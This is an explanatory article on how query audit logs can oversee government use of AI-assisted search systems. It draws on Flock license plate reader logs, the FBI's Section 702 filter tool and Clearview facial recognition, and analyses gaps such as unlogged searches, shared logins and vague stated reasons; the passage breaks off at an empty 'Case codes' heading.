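# Query audit logs as a tool for overseeing government use of AI

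## What a query log records and who reads it

A query log is the record a computer system keeps of each search made in it. Police forces and intelligence agencies keep query logs for databases of criminal records, vehicle sightings, faces and intercepted communications. Several of these systems use AI to read license plates from photographs or rank faces by likeness. Each log entry usually gives the searcher's name, the time and a stated reason. After a search, the log may be the only record of what an official asked the system to do. Supervisors, regulators or outsiders can later audit the log, reviewing its entries for searches that broke a rule.

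### One entry, field by field

On May 9, 2025 a sergeant in the sheriff's office of Johnson County, Texas, searched for a woman's car in the network of Flock Safety, a company that supplies plate readers to thousands of US police agencies. A plate reader is a camera system that photographs passing vehicles and stores the plate, time and place for later search. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group known as EFF, obtained the log. With the time of day from The East Hampton Star (2026), which reported on the same search from a village in New York, the entry looks like this:

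| Field | What it holds | The Johnson County entry |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The person who searched | A sergeant, by his own later report |
| Agency | The operator's employer | Johnson County Sheriff's Office |
| Plate | The license plate searched for | The plate of the woman's car |
| Reason | Text the operator types in | "had an abortion, search for female" |
| Case code | A number that ties the search to a file in the agency's records system | The number on the sheriff's incident report |
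| Search time | When the search ran | May 9, 2025, a few minutes before 7 p.m. |
| Time frame | How far back the search reached | One month |
| Cameras | How much of the network it covered | 83,345 cameras in 6,809 networks |

Some of these fields are often empty. An officer can search by description instead of by plate. EFF found that police in Tempe, Arizona, had apparently looked for any red vehicle on the road during a certain period, and that a sheriff's office in Washington state had searched for a "work van," "bus" or "box truck." Flock's logs therefore also have columns for filters, search type and text prompts. The case code, in a column headed "Case #," is missing more often than the plate. Have I Been Flocked?, a website that collects released Flock logs, lists 574 released entries for one agency on its *Agency Records* page. Of these, 377 include a plate and 69 include a case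 code. Local rules differ. Police in Raleigh must document every search with a case, warrant or dispatch number, or some other unique identifier, according to the city's *How Does Raleigh Use Flock Cameras?*

The sergeant's log had a second entry, for an earlier search with the same reason and case code. That search went back one week and covered 17,684 cameras in 1,295 networks. Comparing the two entries reveals that the later search covered nearly five times as many cameras.

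The log entries do not show why the sheriff's office wanted to find the woman. Sheriff Adam King told the news site 404 Media, whose *A Texas Cop Searched License Plate Cameras Nationwide* broke the story that May, that her family feared for her safety. The case code led EFF to an incident report headed as a death investigation, and the lead detective's sworn affidavit describes the death as that of a "non-viable fetus." Deputies had asked prosecutors whether they could charge the woman and learned that they could not. In a report written almost a month after the search, the sergeant said he was concerned for the welfare of the woman and her children. These documents contradict the sheriff's public statement that she was never under investigation, but they do not establish the sergeant's motive. Readers can use a log entry like this one to identify which case file to request.

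### Two logs of the same search

Flock records searches in two audit logs. The organization audit log holds searches by an agency's own staff, and the network audit log holds searches that other agencies ran on that agency's cameras. In a user guide quoted by The Barbed Wire (2025), Flock tells customers to run a network audit "to see who has searched your network." The two logs have the same columns, according to the field lists in Have I Been Flocked?'s *How to Request Audit Logs*, but asterisks replace the operator's name and the plate in the network audit log.

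Johnson County's organization audit log thus identifies the sergeant and the car. Other agencies' network audit logs show that somebody in the Johnson County Sheriff's Office ran the search, along with the time, the reason and the number of cameras searched. 404 Media found the search in police logs from Yakima and Prosser, Washington, and Mount Prospect, Illinois. The search also reached at least 11 cameras in East Hampton Village. The Star counted more than 5.4 million times that outside agencies had accessed the village's plate data.

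This duplication matters for oversight because a sheriff who would rather not release an entry can't control the copies held in thousands of other places, and a records request to any one of them may reveal it. The ACLU, a civil liberties organization, says the stated reason for a search stays permanently in the log of every agency whose cameras it covered, and that about 75% of Flock's police customers share their data nationally. The copies contain less than the original, however, so a reader in Yakima who wants to know which officer searched for which car has to ask the agency in Texas.

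Some agencies also publish a much less detailed file on a "transparency portal." The file replaces the officer's name with a code. Each agency configures the remaining fields, and Flock Safety now gives agencies more freedom to do so.

### Permission before a search, audit after it

Nobody had to approve the Johnson County search. EFF and other civil liberties groups argue that the law should require a warrant for such searches. Currently, officers see a prompt to enter a reason for the search, and they usually type a few words or only one.

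A judge who refuses a warrant, or a supervisor who refuses permission, stops the search before anyone learns where a car has been. But the approver sees each request separately and mostly has to rely on what the applicant chooses to put in it. An audit happens after the search, so it cannot take the information back, but it can lead to discipline, give a defendant grounds to challenge evidence, and discourage misuse by other officers if they believe somebody may read the log.

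The main argument for relying on audits is that there are too many searches for courts to review. EFF's dataset holds more than 12 million searches, logged by more than 3,900 agencies over about ten months, or roughly 40,000 a day. But the number is high partly because officers don't need a warrant. If they had to apply for one, they would search less often and have less reason to search 6,809 networks for a car that might never have left the county.

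Some controls fall between the two. Flock has built a filter that excludes Illinois cameras from a search when the officer's stated reason contains terms for a purpose that Illinois law forbids, so access to those cameras depends on how the officer words the reason. Fortune (2026) reported that the company also plans to lock out users whose searches its audit tool flags as abnormal until their agency has completed a review.

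### The readers

Supervisors have the fullest view because they can open the organization audit log, which includes names and plates. In FOX6 News's *Milwaukee police audit shows Flock camera uses, possible misuse*, Flock spokesperson Paris Lewbel said that command staff and internal affairs can see exactly what officers search for, and that investigators had used the logs to hold an officer accountable. Lewbel put the number of misuse cases nationwide at fewer than 15, among 140,000 users. That figure counts only detected misuse, so it would be just as low if misuse were common but supervisors seldom checked the logs. There is some evidence that they seldom do. The University of Washington Center for Human Rights reports that several Washington agencies, including Everett, Kent and Tukwila, wholly or partly refused requests for their Flock audits. They argued that the audits were not public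 records because the agencies had never consulted them.

Inspectors work outside the chain of command, but often close to it. According to a City of Austin audit, the Texas city's police department has its own Risk Management Unit, which must audit the plate-reader program every quarter. The separate Office of Police Oversight receives regular briefings from police staff, which are less direct than reading the log entries. Data protection authorities in Europe are in a stronger position because they can demand the logs themselves.

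Courts read entries when a prosecution or lawsuit depends on a particular search, and they may examine a few lines closely without ever seeing the rest of the log. Journalists and volunteer researchers have used public records laws to obtain millions of lines from many agencies, usually with names and plates masked. Rose Terse, a user of the public records request platform MuckRock, obtained both the Yakima and the Prosser data that 404 Media used.

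The people whose cars or faces officials search for can learn the least from these logs. A driver who obtained East Hampton Village's network audit log would find asterisks instead of plate numbers. To learn of a search by a distant agency, the driver would have to guess which agency to ask, then obtain that agency's organization audit log.

### The legal duty to log

In the European Union, the duty to keep logs comes from Article 25 of the Law Enforcement Directive, which covers police and criminal justice authorities. Member states must provide for logs of at least six operations on personal data in automated systems: collection, alteration, consultation (which includes searches), disclosure, combination and erasure. The log of a consultation must make it possible to establish its justification, date and time and, "as far as possible," the identity of the person who consulted the data.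 Authorities may use the logs only to verify that processing was lawful, to monitor themselves, to keep the data intact and secure, and in criminal proceedings. They must give the logs to the data protection supervisor on request. The listed uses do not include press or public inquiry, which is a large difference from the American position.

Section 62 of the UK's Data Protection Act 2018 lists the same six operations. It also required a justification until the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* removed that requirement. The British data protection regulator, the ICO, now describes a log in its guidance *What is logging?* as a record of the "who, what and when" of an action.

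American agencies that handle criminal justice information must follow the FBI's *Criminal Justice Information Services (CJIS) Security Policy* (2024). Each audit record must establish the type of event, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and the identity of the people or things involved. The list does not include the searcher's reason. For searches of the Interstate Identification Index, the national index of criminal histories, the log must also identify the operator, the requestor, the receiving agency and any secondary recipient. Agencies must keep the records for at least a year and review them weekly for "inappropriate or unusual activity." Reviewers' focus is likely to reflect the policy's purpose, which is information security. Its discussion of the weekly review mentions remote access, configuration settings, temperature and humidity. An authorized officer who looks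 up a former partner from the usual desk may appear normal by those measures. Version 6.1 replaced this text in June 2026, but the changes listed in the California Department of Justice's *Information Bulletin* (2026) do not affect what an audit record must contain.

California's SB 34, passed in 2015, deals specifically with plate readers. Under Counsel Stack's *Cal. Civil Code* (2026), an operator that accesses plate data, or gives others access, must record the date and time, the plate or other data used to search, the searcher's username and organization, and the purpose. The organization's name lets someone reading the log check compliance with other rules. According to the California State Assembly's *SB 274* (2025) analysis, one such rule forbids a public agency to share plate data with anyone except another public agency.

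### The chance that a log exposes an improper search

These duties mostly concern what goes into the log. Whether an improper search comes to light depends on a longer chain of events, and a simple product describes it:

P(exposed) = P(recorded) × P(tied to the right person, if recorded) × P(reviewed, given those) × P(recognized as improper, given all three)

Each factor is the probability that a step succeeds, given that the earlier steps did. Suppose the four factors are 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.3, numbers invented for illustration. Out of 1,000 improper searches, 900 would leave an entry, and 810 of those entries would carry the right name. Somebody would review 81 of the 810 and recognize about 24 as improper. The chance of exposure would be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.3, or about 2.4%.

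If the agency perfected its recording and its user accounts, the first two factors would rise to 1 and the chance would be 3%. A product of probabilities can't exceed the smallest of them, so while only one entry in ten gets a review, the chance can't exceed 10%, however good everything else becomes. Raising the review rate from 0.1 to 0.3, with the other invented figures at their original values, would triple the chance to about 7.3%.

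Other properties of a log matter because they affect these four factors. A truthful reason makes an improper search easier to recognize. Opening the log to outsiders adds reviewers. Deleting an entry before anyone reads it has the same effect as never recording it, so protection against tampering belongs with the first factor.

The factors have to describe improper searches, which may differ a good deal from searches in general. A system that logs 99% of all searches gives little protection if the misuse happens in the other 1%, and an officer with something to hide has reason to borrow a colleague's login and type something bland, which lowers two factors at once. Repeated misuse is easier to catch, but only up to a point. At 2.4% per search, an officer who made 50 improper searches would have about a 70% chance of being exposed at least once if each search were an independent draw. But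 searches are seldom independent. For example, if nobody at the agency ever opens the log, making more searches doesn't raise the chance of exposure.

The second factor matters less when the misconduct is the agency's own. The network audit logs that reached 404 Media masked the sergeant's name, but the agency's name was enough to start the inquiry. The fourth factor was decisive in that case. The ACLU points out that the story would never have come out if the officer had left the word "abortion" out of the reason field.

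## Searches that leave no record or carry the wrong name

The first factor in that product, the chance that a search leaves an entry, depends on what the system's builders count as a search. Typing a name into a search box clearly counts, but clicking on a name in a list of results to see only that person's messages is harder to classify. For an unknown period ending in early 2025, FBI staff could read Americans' intercepted communications this way, and the FBI did not treat the clicks as searches.

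### The FBI's filter

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows US agencies to collect the calls, emails and texts of foreigners abroad without a warrant. When a targeted foreigner writes to an American, the agencies collect that message too. They store these communications and search them later. A search that uses a term identifying an American or US resident, such as an email address, is a US person query. The FBI must keep a record of every such term. Its staff must also write down the factual basis for the search and, except in emergencies, get approval before running it.

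The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion* (2025) describes how the FBI's "advanced filter function" worked. A user chose an FBI case file or a targeted account from a menu or search bar. The tool showed the targets' communications and listed the "participants" who had been in contact with them, at least sometimes with the number of times each one appeared. The user could then select a participant, who might be an American, and review that person's communications without having typed a name.

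Lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division, who oversee the FBI's use of Section 702, learned of the tool in August 2024, according to *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*, a Just Security essay that argues for a warrant requirement. They did not tell the court what the tool did until February 2025. When a user selected a participant, the tool ran a new query of the raw data with the participant's account as the search term. By March 10, the FBI had switched it off at the lawyers' direction.

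The delay makes some sense if the lawyers were unsure whether the tool searched or only sorted. When a user has already retrieved a target's messages under the rules, filtering them to one correspondent reveals nothing new, and there is a reasonable case for not logging every such click. But the rules exist because a US person query usually follows from an interest in a particular American who was never a target, as the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court points out. A user who picks one American out of a list has that interest whether the software fetches the messages again or hides the others. This tool did fetch them again, so the FBI should have logged the selections even if only retrieving messages counts as a query.

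As a result, several safeguards failed together. Just Security reports that FBI staff probably neither recorded their reasons for the searches nor got approval, and that the Justice Department did not carry out the audit the law requires for every US person query. The lawyers later told the court that the division "does not presently have access to historical data" that would show whether the searches were proper. They were still working with the FBI to find out what records of the tool's use might exist. The court's opinion doesn't give the number of searches, and it is unclear how long the tool had been running before August 2024.

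The missing searches also make the compliance rates that officials cite less reliable. Between April 2024 and March 2025, the court received notices covering some 4,732 US person queries that the Justice Department had reviewed. Of these, 31, or 0.66%, broke the querying standard. But the reviewers worked from searches that staff had marked as US person queries, and nobody marked the ones made through the filter. If, to use invented numbers, staff made another 1,000 searches through the filter and a fifth of these broke the standard, the true rate would be (31 + 200) / (4,732 + 1,000), or about 4%, six times the reported rate.

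The court considered filters again in 2026. On March 17 it approved another year of collection but raised concerns about filtering tools at the FBI, the NSA and other agencies, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026). The New York Times reported that the judge had ordered the agencies to rebuild the tools, because narrowing a foreign target's messages to those of one American is effectively a US person query. If that report is correct, the court has adopted the broader view of what a search is. The government planned to appeal, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ to appeal intelligence court ruling over use of spying power* (2026).

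The ruling is still secret. According to VPNLab.io's *Senators: US is illegally hiding a secret FISA court ruling* (2026), which summarizes reporting by WIRED, the legal deadline for releasing it passed on September 13, and the FBI had turned a rebuilt version of its filter back on. EPIC, a privacy group, sued for the ruling on November 24. Section 702 lapsed in June, but the court's approval allows collection to continue until March 2027, so the agencies are still running searches, and the public cannot read the court's main criticism of the rules they follow.

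### Why the FBI's yearly counts are not one series

The government publishes a yearly count of the FBI's US person queries. Opponents of a warrant requirement cite the drop in this count as evidence that Congress's 2024 reforms are working.

| Year | Published figure | What it counts | What had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Up to 3.4 million | Searches of combined FBI systems that included Section 702 data | Staff had to opt out of searching the Section 702 data |
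| 2022 | About 200,000 | Searches | Staff had to opt in |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Roughly, the number of people searched for | New counting method |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Roughly, the number of people searched for | Searches through the filter missing |
| 2025 | 7,413 | Roughly, the number of people searched for | Searches through the filter missing for at least the first months |

In 2021, a search of the FBI's combined systems covered intercepted communications by default, so an agent who looked up a name for an unrelated purpose could add to the count of searches of those communications without wanting anyone's emails. Once agents had to opt in, the count fell by about 94%. The drop was a gain for privacy because the FBI searched intercepted messages far less often, but it doesn't show that agents had become less interested in Americans.

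The counting method changed next. If an agent searches for the same person ten times, that counts as ten searches under the old method but as roughly one person under the new one. Some of the drop to 57,094 therefore comes from the new method rather than from any change in what agents did.

AP's *Report finds big drop in FBI's use of intelligence database* (2025) described the 2024 figure as a plunge from 2023. Both figures come from after the change in method, so they are easier to compare. But the 2024 figure omits the searches made through the filter, and the 2023 figure may omit some too.

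The FBI's count of queries rose by about a third in 2025. The reporting year runs from December to November, so the filter was available for at least the last few months of the 2024 reporting year, and possibly all of it, but for only the first few months of the next. Figures in Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* are evidence against one possible explanation, that staff who lost the filter switched to ordinary queries, which the FBI does count. In 2024, 38% of the counted queries returned some Section 702 data, and in 2025 only 28% did. About 2,100 queries therefore returned data in each year, and the increase consisted almost entirely of searches that found nothing. The filter listed only people who already appeared in the data, so queries made in its place would normally have found something.

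The 2025 figure may omit more searches than the table suggests. The Brennan Center's briefing *FISA Section 702* (2026) concludes from press reports on the secret ruling that the FBI, the NSA and the CIA all left out searches made through similar tools that year. The center is a law institute that campaigns for a warrant requirement. Its conclusion is plausible, but nobody outside government can check it until the ruling is public.

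A search can also be logged but left out of the count because it was mislabeled. In a December 2024 quarterly report, the government listed 2,275 US person queries by the FBI, along with 56 queries that staff had wrongly marked as not involving a US person. It also found 261 queries wrongly marked as involving a US person, 113 of them deliberately while testing the system. The 56 errors matter more for oversight because they let searches escape the review that every US person query is supposed to get.

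### Searches in somebody else's system

A police department's logs of its own databases don't record searches that officers run elsewhere, so the chief may not know about them. Clearview AI, a company that compares faces with billions of photographs copied from the web, used to offer free trials to almost any officer with a work email address. In 2021 BuzzFeed News published an analysis of leaked data on nearly 340,000 Clearview searches run by people at 1,803 public agencies between 2018 and February 2020.

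The reporters asked every agency about its use. Of these, 337 confirmed that employees had tried the software, 210 denied it, and most did not answer. Officials at 34 public bodies said they had found employees using it without approval. Another 69 first denied any use and later discovered it. A police captain in Chula Vista, California, insisted that officers "can't sign up for something like that on their own," and later learned that a few had. Police in Tacoma, Washington, also denied use at first, but one officer there had run nearly 800 searches during a year-long trial.

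Clearview held the records of these searches, so a chief who checked the department's own systems, or a resident who asked the department for its logs, would have found nothing. Clearview neither confirmed nor disputed that the leaked data were authentic, and some of the searches were demonstrations or officers trying the software on colleagues. Still, the agencies' own corrections support the central finding. The Vallejo police gave Open Vallejo, a local news site in California, a denial, then admitted about two hours later that staff had used a free trial, which command staff could have learned at any time by asking.

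After March 2020, Clearview began to require a superior's approval for trials and an administrator to monitor use. By 2021, it said on its website that officers had to provide a case number before searching. But these safeguards came from the company, so a department that relies on them depends on its supplier to oversee its officers.

Federal agencies had the same problem. In June 2021, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reported on 14 agencies whose staff used facial recognition systems belonging to state, local or private bodies. Thirteen of the agencies did not track which of these systems their employees used. One told GAO that its employees used none, then polled them and learned that they had run more than 1,000 searches.

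GAO recommended that all 13 agencies start tracking this use. In a second report, in September 2023, it counted about 63,000 searches on outside facial recognition services by agencies in the Justice and Homeland Security departments between October 2019 and March 2022. This was an undercount, because the FBI could not account for all its searches and Customs and Border Protection had no figures, although the data that BuzzFeed News analyzed listed nearly 7,500 Clearview searches by Customs and Border Protection employees. Both departments adopted general policies on facial recognition later in 2023. An agency can require staff to report the outside systems they use, but it can't easily check whether they do without access to the supplier's log.

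An officer doesn't need an account if another agency will run the search as a favor. The Illinois secretary of state's office, which ran nearly 8,900 Clearview searches, told BuzzFeed News that it did so "to assist other law enforcement agencies in their investigations." The supplier's log lists such a search under the agency that ran it. The requesting agency has no entry, so an auditor reading its log wouldn't learn that one of its detectives had used facial recognition. The FBI's rules for the national index of criminal histories address this by requiring the log to identify both the person who requested the search and the person who ran it.

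Police in New Orleans received facial recognition results without requesting each one. The Washington Post reported in May 2025 that Project NOLA, a private nonprofit with a network of more than 200 cameras, had spent two years comparing the faces of passers-by with a watchlist and sending alerts to officers' phones. A city ordinance allowed facial recognition only for identifying particular suspects in serious cases and required the police to report each use to the city council. The police left these alerts out of their reports. The police superintendent suspended the alerts in April 2025, after the Post began asking questions. Because no officer had typed a query, a log of officers' searches would not have included these alerts. A useful record would have needed to include each addition to the watchlist and every alert that followed.

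### Searches that a filter blocks

Some systems refuse a search because of how the user words it. *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data* (van Pelt, 2025) reports that Flock does not log searches that its software flags as problematic. This would be a serious gap, because an officer could enter an improper reason, be refused, and try again with an acceptable one, and the log would show only the second attempt.

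At least some searches blocked by Flock's moderation software still leave an entry in the audit log. The network audit log of the police in Dunwoody, Georgia, has a column for the software's decision on each text prompt. *Who Is Flock Intelligence?*, a 2026 article on the website Have I Been Flocked?, lists blocked prompts from this log, including "car with two occupants" and "crazy looking car." Prompts about Trump stickers drew a warning but went through.

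But this column covers descriptions of vehicles and people. Van Pelt seems to have meant the officer's stated reason, so the Dunwoody prompts don't show whether Flock logs a search that it rejects because of that reason. The article attributes the claim to a company announcement but doesn't quote it. A records officer could find out by entering a forbidden reason on a test account and then looking for the attempt in the organization audit log.

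### Whose name is in the entry

In August 2018 the Frankfurt lawyer Seda Başay-Yıldız received a fax that threatened to kill her young daughter and gave the family's home address. She had represented relatives of a man murdered by the neo-Nazi group NSU, and the sender signed the fax "NSU 2.0." Shortly before it arrived, somebody had used a policewoman's login to look up Başay-Yıldız's details on a computer at Frankfurt's first police precinct.

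Investigators used the log to trace the search to a precinct, a computer and an account, but not to a person, because other officers could use the same login. The inquiry also uncovered a chat group in which police officers shared far-right material. In 2022 a Frankfurt court convicted a man from Berlin, who was not a police officer, of sending a long series of "NSU 2.0" threats. Prosecutors thought he could have obtained the details by telephoning the police and posing as an official, which would still mean that someone at that computer ran the search. Başay-Yıldız continued to suspect an officer.

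Sharing an account can also hide which agency is searching. In Loveland, Colorado, a federal agent searched Flock's license plate readers through a city police account. Other agencies whose cameras the agent searched would have seen Loveland's name in their network audit logs and had no reason to suspect federal involvement. This is worse than a mix-up between two colleagues because outsiders use the agency's name to decide which laws apply to a search and where to send their questions.

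An audit log can correctly name the officer who ran a search but omit the person who wanted the information. In May 2025, 404 Media used the network audit log of the police in Danville, Illinois, to identify more than 4,000 searches that local and state officers had apparently run for federal agencies or for immigration enforcement. Immigration and Customs Enforcement had no contract with Flock at the time. The officers used their own accounts, and the reporters found the searches because many officers had typed words such as "ICE" or "immigration" as the reason. The reporters could not count similar searches for which officers had typed "investigation" instead.

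Flock told customers in December 2025 that leaving names and plates out of network audit logs would protect officers and active investigations, according to an email quoted by van Pelt. An agency can still ask another police department who ran a search. But Dunwoody's log shows 606 searches from August to December 2025 by an organization called "Flock Intelligence," which is not a police agency, and it's less clear whom to ask about those. Asterisks replace the operator's name, the filters and the case number in all 606 entries.

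About 80% of these searches were text prompts, and variations on "armored truck" came up every month. *Who Is Flock Intelligence?* suggests explanations ranging from product tests to employees selling information to criminals. It considers tests unlikely because the searches went on for months, but a company developing an image search might well repeat the same prompts for months to see whether the results improve. The log entries are consistent with both explanations, and only Flock knows who ran the searches. Searches by four other organizations with Flock in their names, one of them a demonstration account, bring the total in Dunwoody's log to about 950. On the day the article appeared, according to its author, the police and Flock's chief legal officer told the city council that only police agencies had access.

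Software can also blur the record when nothing marks its actions as automated. The FBI used automated alerts to mark intercepted material, for example to label items that seemed empty. Its deletion software treated any marked item as reviewed by staff, and so might keep it longer than the rules allowed. When the FBI tried to work out how much it had wrongly kept, it could not tell which markings came from alerts and which from people, according to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. The court thought the harm was probably small because the items contained little data.

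The usual way to prevent searches from being logged under the wrong name is multi-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code from a phone or a physical key. This stops anyone who has only the password, whether an outsider who stole it or a colleague who found it on a note. It also makes lending an account more awkward, since the owner has to hand over the key or read out a new code for each login. That makes it harder for the owner to claim not to have known someone else was using the account.

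Multi-factor login does much less once somebody has logged in. If an officer walks away from an open session, the next person to sit down searches under the officer's name, even if the officer used a second factor at the start of the shift. Shorter sessions help, as does requiring the second factor again before a sensitive search, but an account's owner can still choose to lend it. Multi-factor login also has no effect when an officer runs a search for somebody else, because the entry correctly names the officer who logged in. To identify the person who asked for the search, the log needs a separate requestor field, and the officer has to fill it in truthfully.

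## The reason field: free text, menus and case numbers

An officer with something to hide can falsify the reason field, just as they can a requestor field. Outsiders have still learned a great deal from it, because many officers wrote down exactly what they were doing. Flock has redesigned the field repeatedly since June 2025. It began filtering out searches whose stated reason contained certain words, then made officers choose an offense from a menu, and now plans to require a case code for every search.

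### What officers typed into an empty box

Until late 2025, Flock users could type almost anything as the reason for a search. EFF has published a series of studies of these entries. It obtains audit logs through public records requests, combines them and searches the reason field for revealing words, then asks some of the agencies to explain their entries.

| What EFF looked for | Dates of the searches | Agencies | Searches found |
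|---|---|---|---|
| Protest terms, such as "no kings" | December 2024 to October 2025 | More than 50 | Hundreds |
| "Roma" or a slur for Romani people | June 2024 to October 2025 | More than 80 | Hundreds |
| School residency checks in Buford, Georgia | January 2025 to March 2026 | 1 | More than 375 |
| "TBD" | 2023 to late 2025 | More than 30 | More than 6,300 |

The protest study draws on EFF's dataset of more than 12 million searches. Officers often entered only the word "protest" as their reason. Police in Tulsa, Oklahoma, logged at least 38 protest searches, and the Border Patrol ran three under "Portland Riots." Some officers were investigating threats against the protesters. Police in Wichita, Kansas, for example, ran 22 searches about a tip that somebody meant to cause harm at protests.

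A word search like this misses officers who avoided the word and catches some who used it innocently. In the study of anti-Romani language, EFF dropped one agency after learning that the word was a person's name. Police in Davidson, North Carolina, had logged a search as "Employment Background," which looked like a check on a job applicant. Their chief told EFF that the investigator searched because the background check had turned up a possible breach of a protective order.

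Other agencies confirmed what EFF suspected and defended it. Buford City Schools, a district of about 6,000 students, uses plate readers to check that families live where they say they do. These checks made up more than half of the school police's searches over 15 months, and some reached more than 5,800 networks. Police in Fairfax County, Virginia, logged more than 150 searches under terms such as "roma crew burglaries," and said detectives had to use the wording already attached to a case. Police in Irvine, California, were more apologetic, and their representative suggested that officers could "use a case number or use a different term." That would make the log less offensive but less informative, and officers could keep running the same searches.

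Revealing entries are a tiny part of the logs. EFF reviewed 12 million searches and found hundreds related to protests, while about 20%, or roughly 2.4 million, had a vague reason such as "investigation," "suspect" or "query." In Norfolk, Virginia, lawyers suing the city over its cameras found that three entries, "cj," "stolen" and "inv," were the reasons given for nearly a third of 230,000 searches over two years, according to the Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026). One officer there repeatedly typed "la la la la" as the reason, and nobody noticed.

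In September 2026, EFF published a collection of entries that gave no reason. *The High Crime of “LMAO”* (Alajaji and Maass, 2026) describes a Goshen police officer who searched 82,413 cameras in 6,474 networks and typed "idk" ("I don't know"). An officer in Lake County, Indiana, typed "LMAO" for a search of more than 19,000 cameras. The "TBD" entries come from the same study, as reported in *A Cop Searched 19,000 Flock Cameras Across 1,558 Cities. His Reason* (Tech Times UK, 2026). *Cops Search Thousands of Flock Cameras for Reasons of ‘LMAO’* (Koebler, 2026) reports that other officers typed "sexy," "WEIRD KID" or random keystrokes.

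A search can be proper even if the reason entered is nonsense. The officer who typed "robbery I don't remember the case number leave me alone" was probably investigating a robbery. But a supervisor can't tell such a search from an improper one without asking, and by then it may be too late to investigate. One department told EFF that it could do nothing about the entry "idiot" because its union contract allowed internal investigations only within 90 days. Officers who had typed "hehe" and "idk" received counseling.

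### The Johnson County abortion search

The clearest example of a revealing entry comes from Johnson County, Texas. According to documents EFF obtained, a woman took abortion medication over two days in April 2025, and more than two weeks later her partner reported the abortion to the sheriff's office. For their death investigation, deputies collected the partner's photographs and the medication's envelope and instructions. About two and a half hours after the first call, a sergeant who had not been to the house searched for her car and entered "had an abortion, search for female" as the reason.

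Sheriff Adam King said the woman's family feared she would bleed to death and that deputies wanted to get her to a hospital. Flock repeated the sheriff's account and said deputies had been looking for a missing person. In Flock Safety's *Setting the Record Straight* (2025), chief executive Garrett Langley called the claim that police had targeted someone seeking an abortion "unequivocally false." He later told Forbes that in this case "everything's working as it should be."

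The documents contradict much of this. The lead detective's affidavit mentions neither a worried family nor any blood. When the woman came to the sheriff's office a week after the search, officers thought she wanted to give her side of the story about the fetus. They interviewed her, inspected her text messages about the abortion and watched her write a timeline. They learned only afterward that she had come to report an assault. She said her partner had choked her and put a gun to her head less than an hour after the abortion. He later faced charges.

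The best evidence for the welfare explanation is the sergeant's own report, in which he wrote that the partner's call did not make sense to him and that he feared the partner had hurt the woman and her children. He found her car through a commercial database, and Flock returned sightings of it in Dallas. But he wrote the report nearly a week after 404 Media's story appeared, left out the abortion, and did not explain the phrase he had typed.

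404 Media's *Texas Police Used AI to Write Report About Using Flock* quotes a report that another sergeant drafted with Draft One, a product that uses AI to turn body camera audio into police reports. According to the sergeant's report, deputies discussed the "legal implications of the situation," noted that no criminal charge applied to the woman, and considered whether somebody could sue the company that supplied the pill. It doesn't mention a worried family either. A Flock spokesperson replied that, according to the case report, the authorities had said they could not charge her. That is true, but they found out by asking prosecutors whether they could. The sheriff's office has refused to release the body camera footage, which might show why the deputies asked for the search. Their motives may have been mixed, since one officer may have worried about the woman's safety while others considered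 charging her.

The entry is valuable partly because the sergeant typed it before any reporter had taken an interest. The sheriff's statements, Flock's statement and the sergeant's report all came later. The entry was also visible to every agency whose cameras he searched, but this seems to have made little difference. The sheriff's office in Spokane County, Washington, told RANGE Media, a local news outlet, that it noticed the search only after 404 Media's story.

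### Blocked words

Flock Safety launched its first remedy, the filter that blocks forbidden searches of Illinois data, on June 12, 2025. In July, the company added similar filters across California to block searches related to immigration enforcement and reproductive health care. It now offers them to police agencies nationwide. The software excludes only networks that have the filter on, so an officer can still search the others.

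The filter works against officers who openly state a forbidden purpose because they don't know the law or don't expect anyone to enforce it. Flock Safety says 47 agencies have lost access to Illinois data since May 2025 after promising to follow Illinois law and then running searches for purposes it forbids.

But an officer whose search returns no Illinois results can guess which word to leave out. Chad Marlow, a policy lawyer at the ACLU, writes that police quickly realized they could type "investigation" or even "hehehe" to get past the filter. EFF had predicted this in 2025, soon after Flock announced the filter. The filter therefore gives officers a reason to be vague, which makes the log less useful to auditors.

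Press coverage has had the same effect. After reporters used the logs to write about immigration, abortion and protest searches, government surveillance centers warned police to be "as vague as permissible" about their reasons, Koebler reports. This makes any trend in sensitive searches hard to measure. As a hypothetical example, if police run 1,000 immigration searches a month and name the purpose in 40% of them, a reporter can find 400. If a warning reduces that share to 10%, the reporter can find only 100, although police are searching as often as before.

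### A menu of offenses

Since December 2025, officers have had to choose an offense type from a list before they can search. Flock Safety (2026) told California agencies in an email that the list came from NIBRS, the system the FBI uses to classify crimes for national statistics.

A menu prevents officers from entering meaningless text such as "asdfg," and it lets an auditor count every search under an offense without guessing which words officers used for it. Software can also allow or block a search based on the offense selected. In August 2026, *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* (Langley, 2026) announced that cities would be able to choose which offenses other agencies could search their cameras for. A city could, for example, allow searches for stolen vehicles, missing persons and violent crime but block those for immigration enforcement.

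The Johnson County search would have passed that example filter. Flock maintains that the deputies were looking for a missing person, which is one of the permitted categories. An officer who thought of the case as a death investigation could have chosen a violent crime. In either case, nobody reading the offense type would have learned that the search concerned an abortion. EFF calls the menu "a loss for transparency." Many officers select "other" instead of a specific category, according to TechSpot's *Records show police justified Flock license plate searches with answers like "LMAO"* (2026).

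It isn't clear how much free text remains. Koebler describes the menu as a replacement for the text box, but Buford's school police still had residency checks in their log for early 2026, and TechSpot dates some of the joke entries to 2026. Some officers may still be typing a reason in addition to choosing an offense.

By the summer of 2026, Flock had removed typed reasons from network audit logs, so other agencies can no longer read them, according to WDRB's *Flock alters system tracking transparency while shadow of alleged misuse cases expands*. Flock says that activists had used released logs to identify undercover officers, and that the agency that ran the search still has the full entry. An officer can reveal too much in a text box, such as the name of a suspect or an informant. But under the new design, the out-of-state logs in which 404 Media found the Johnson County search would not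 have included the word "abortion." Removing only names and case details from the text would have been less drastic.

### Case codes

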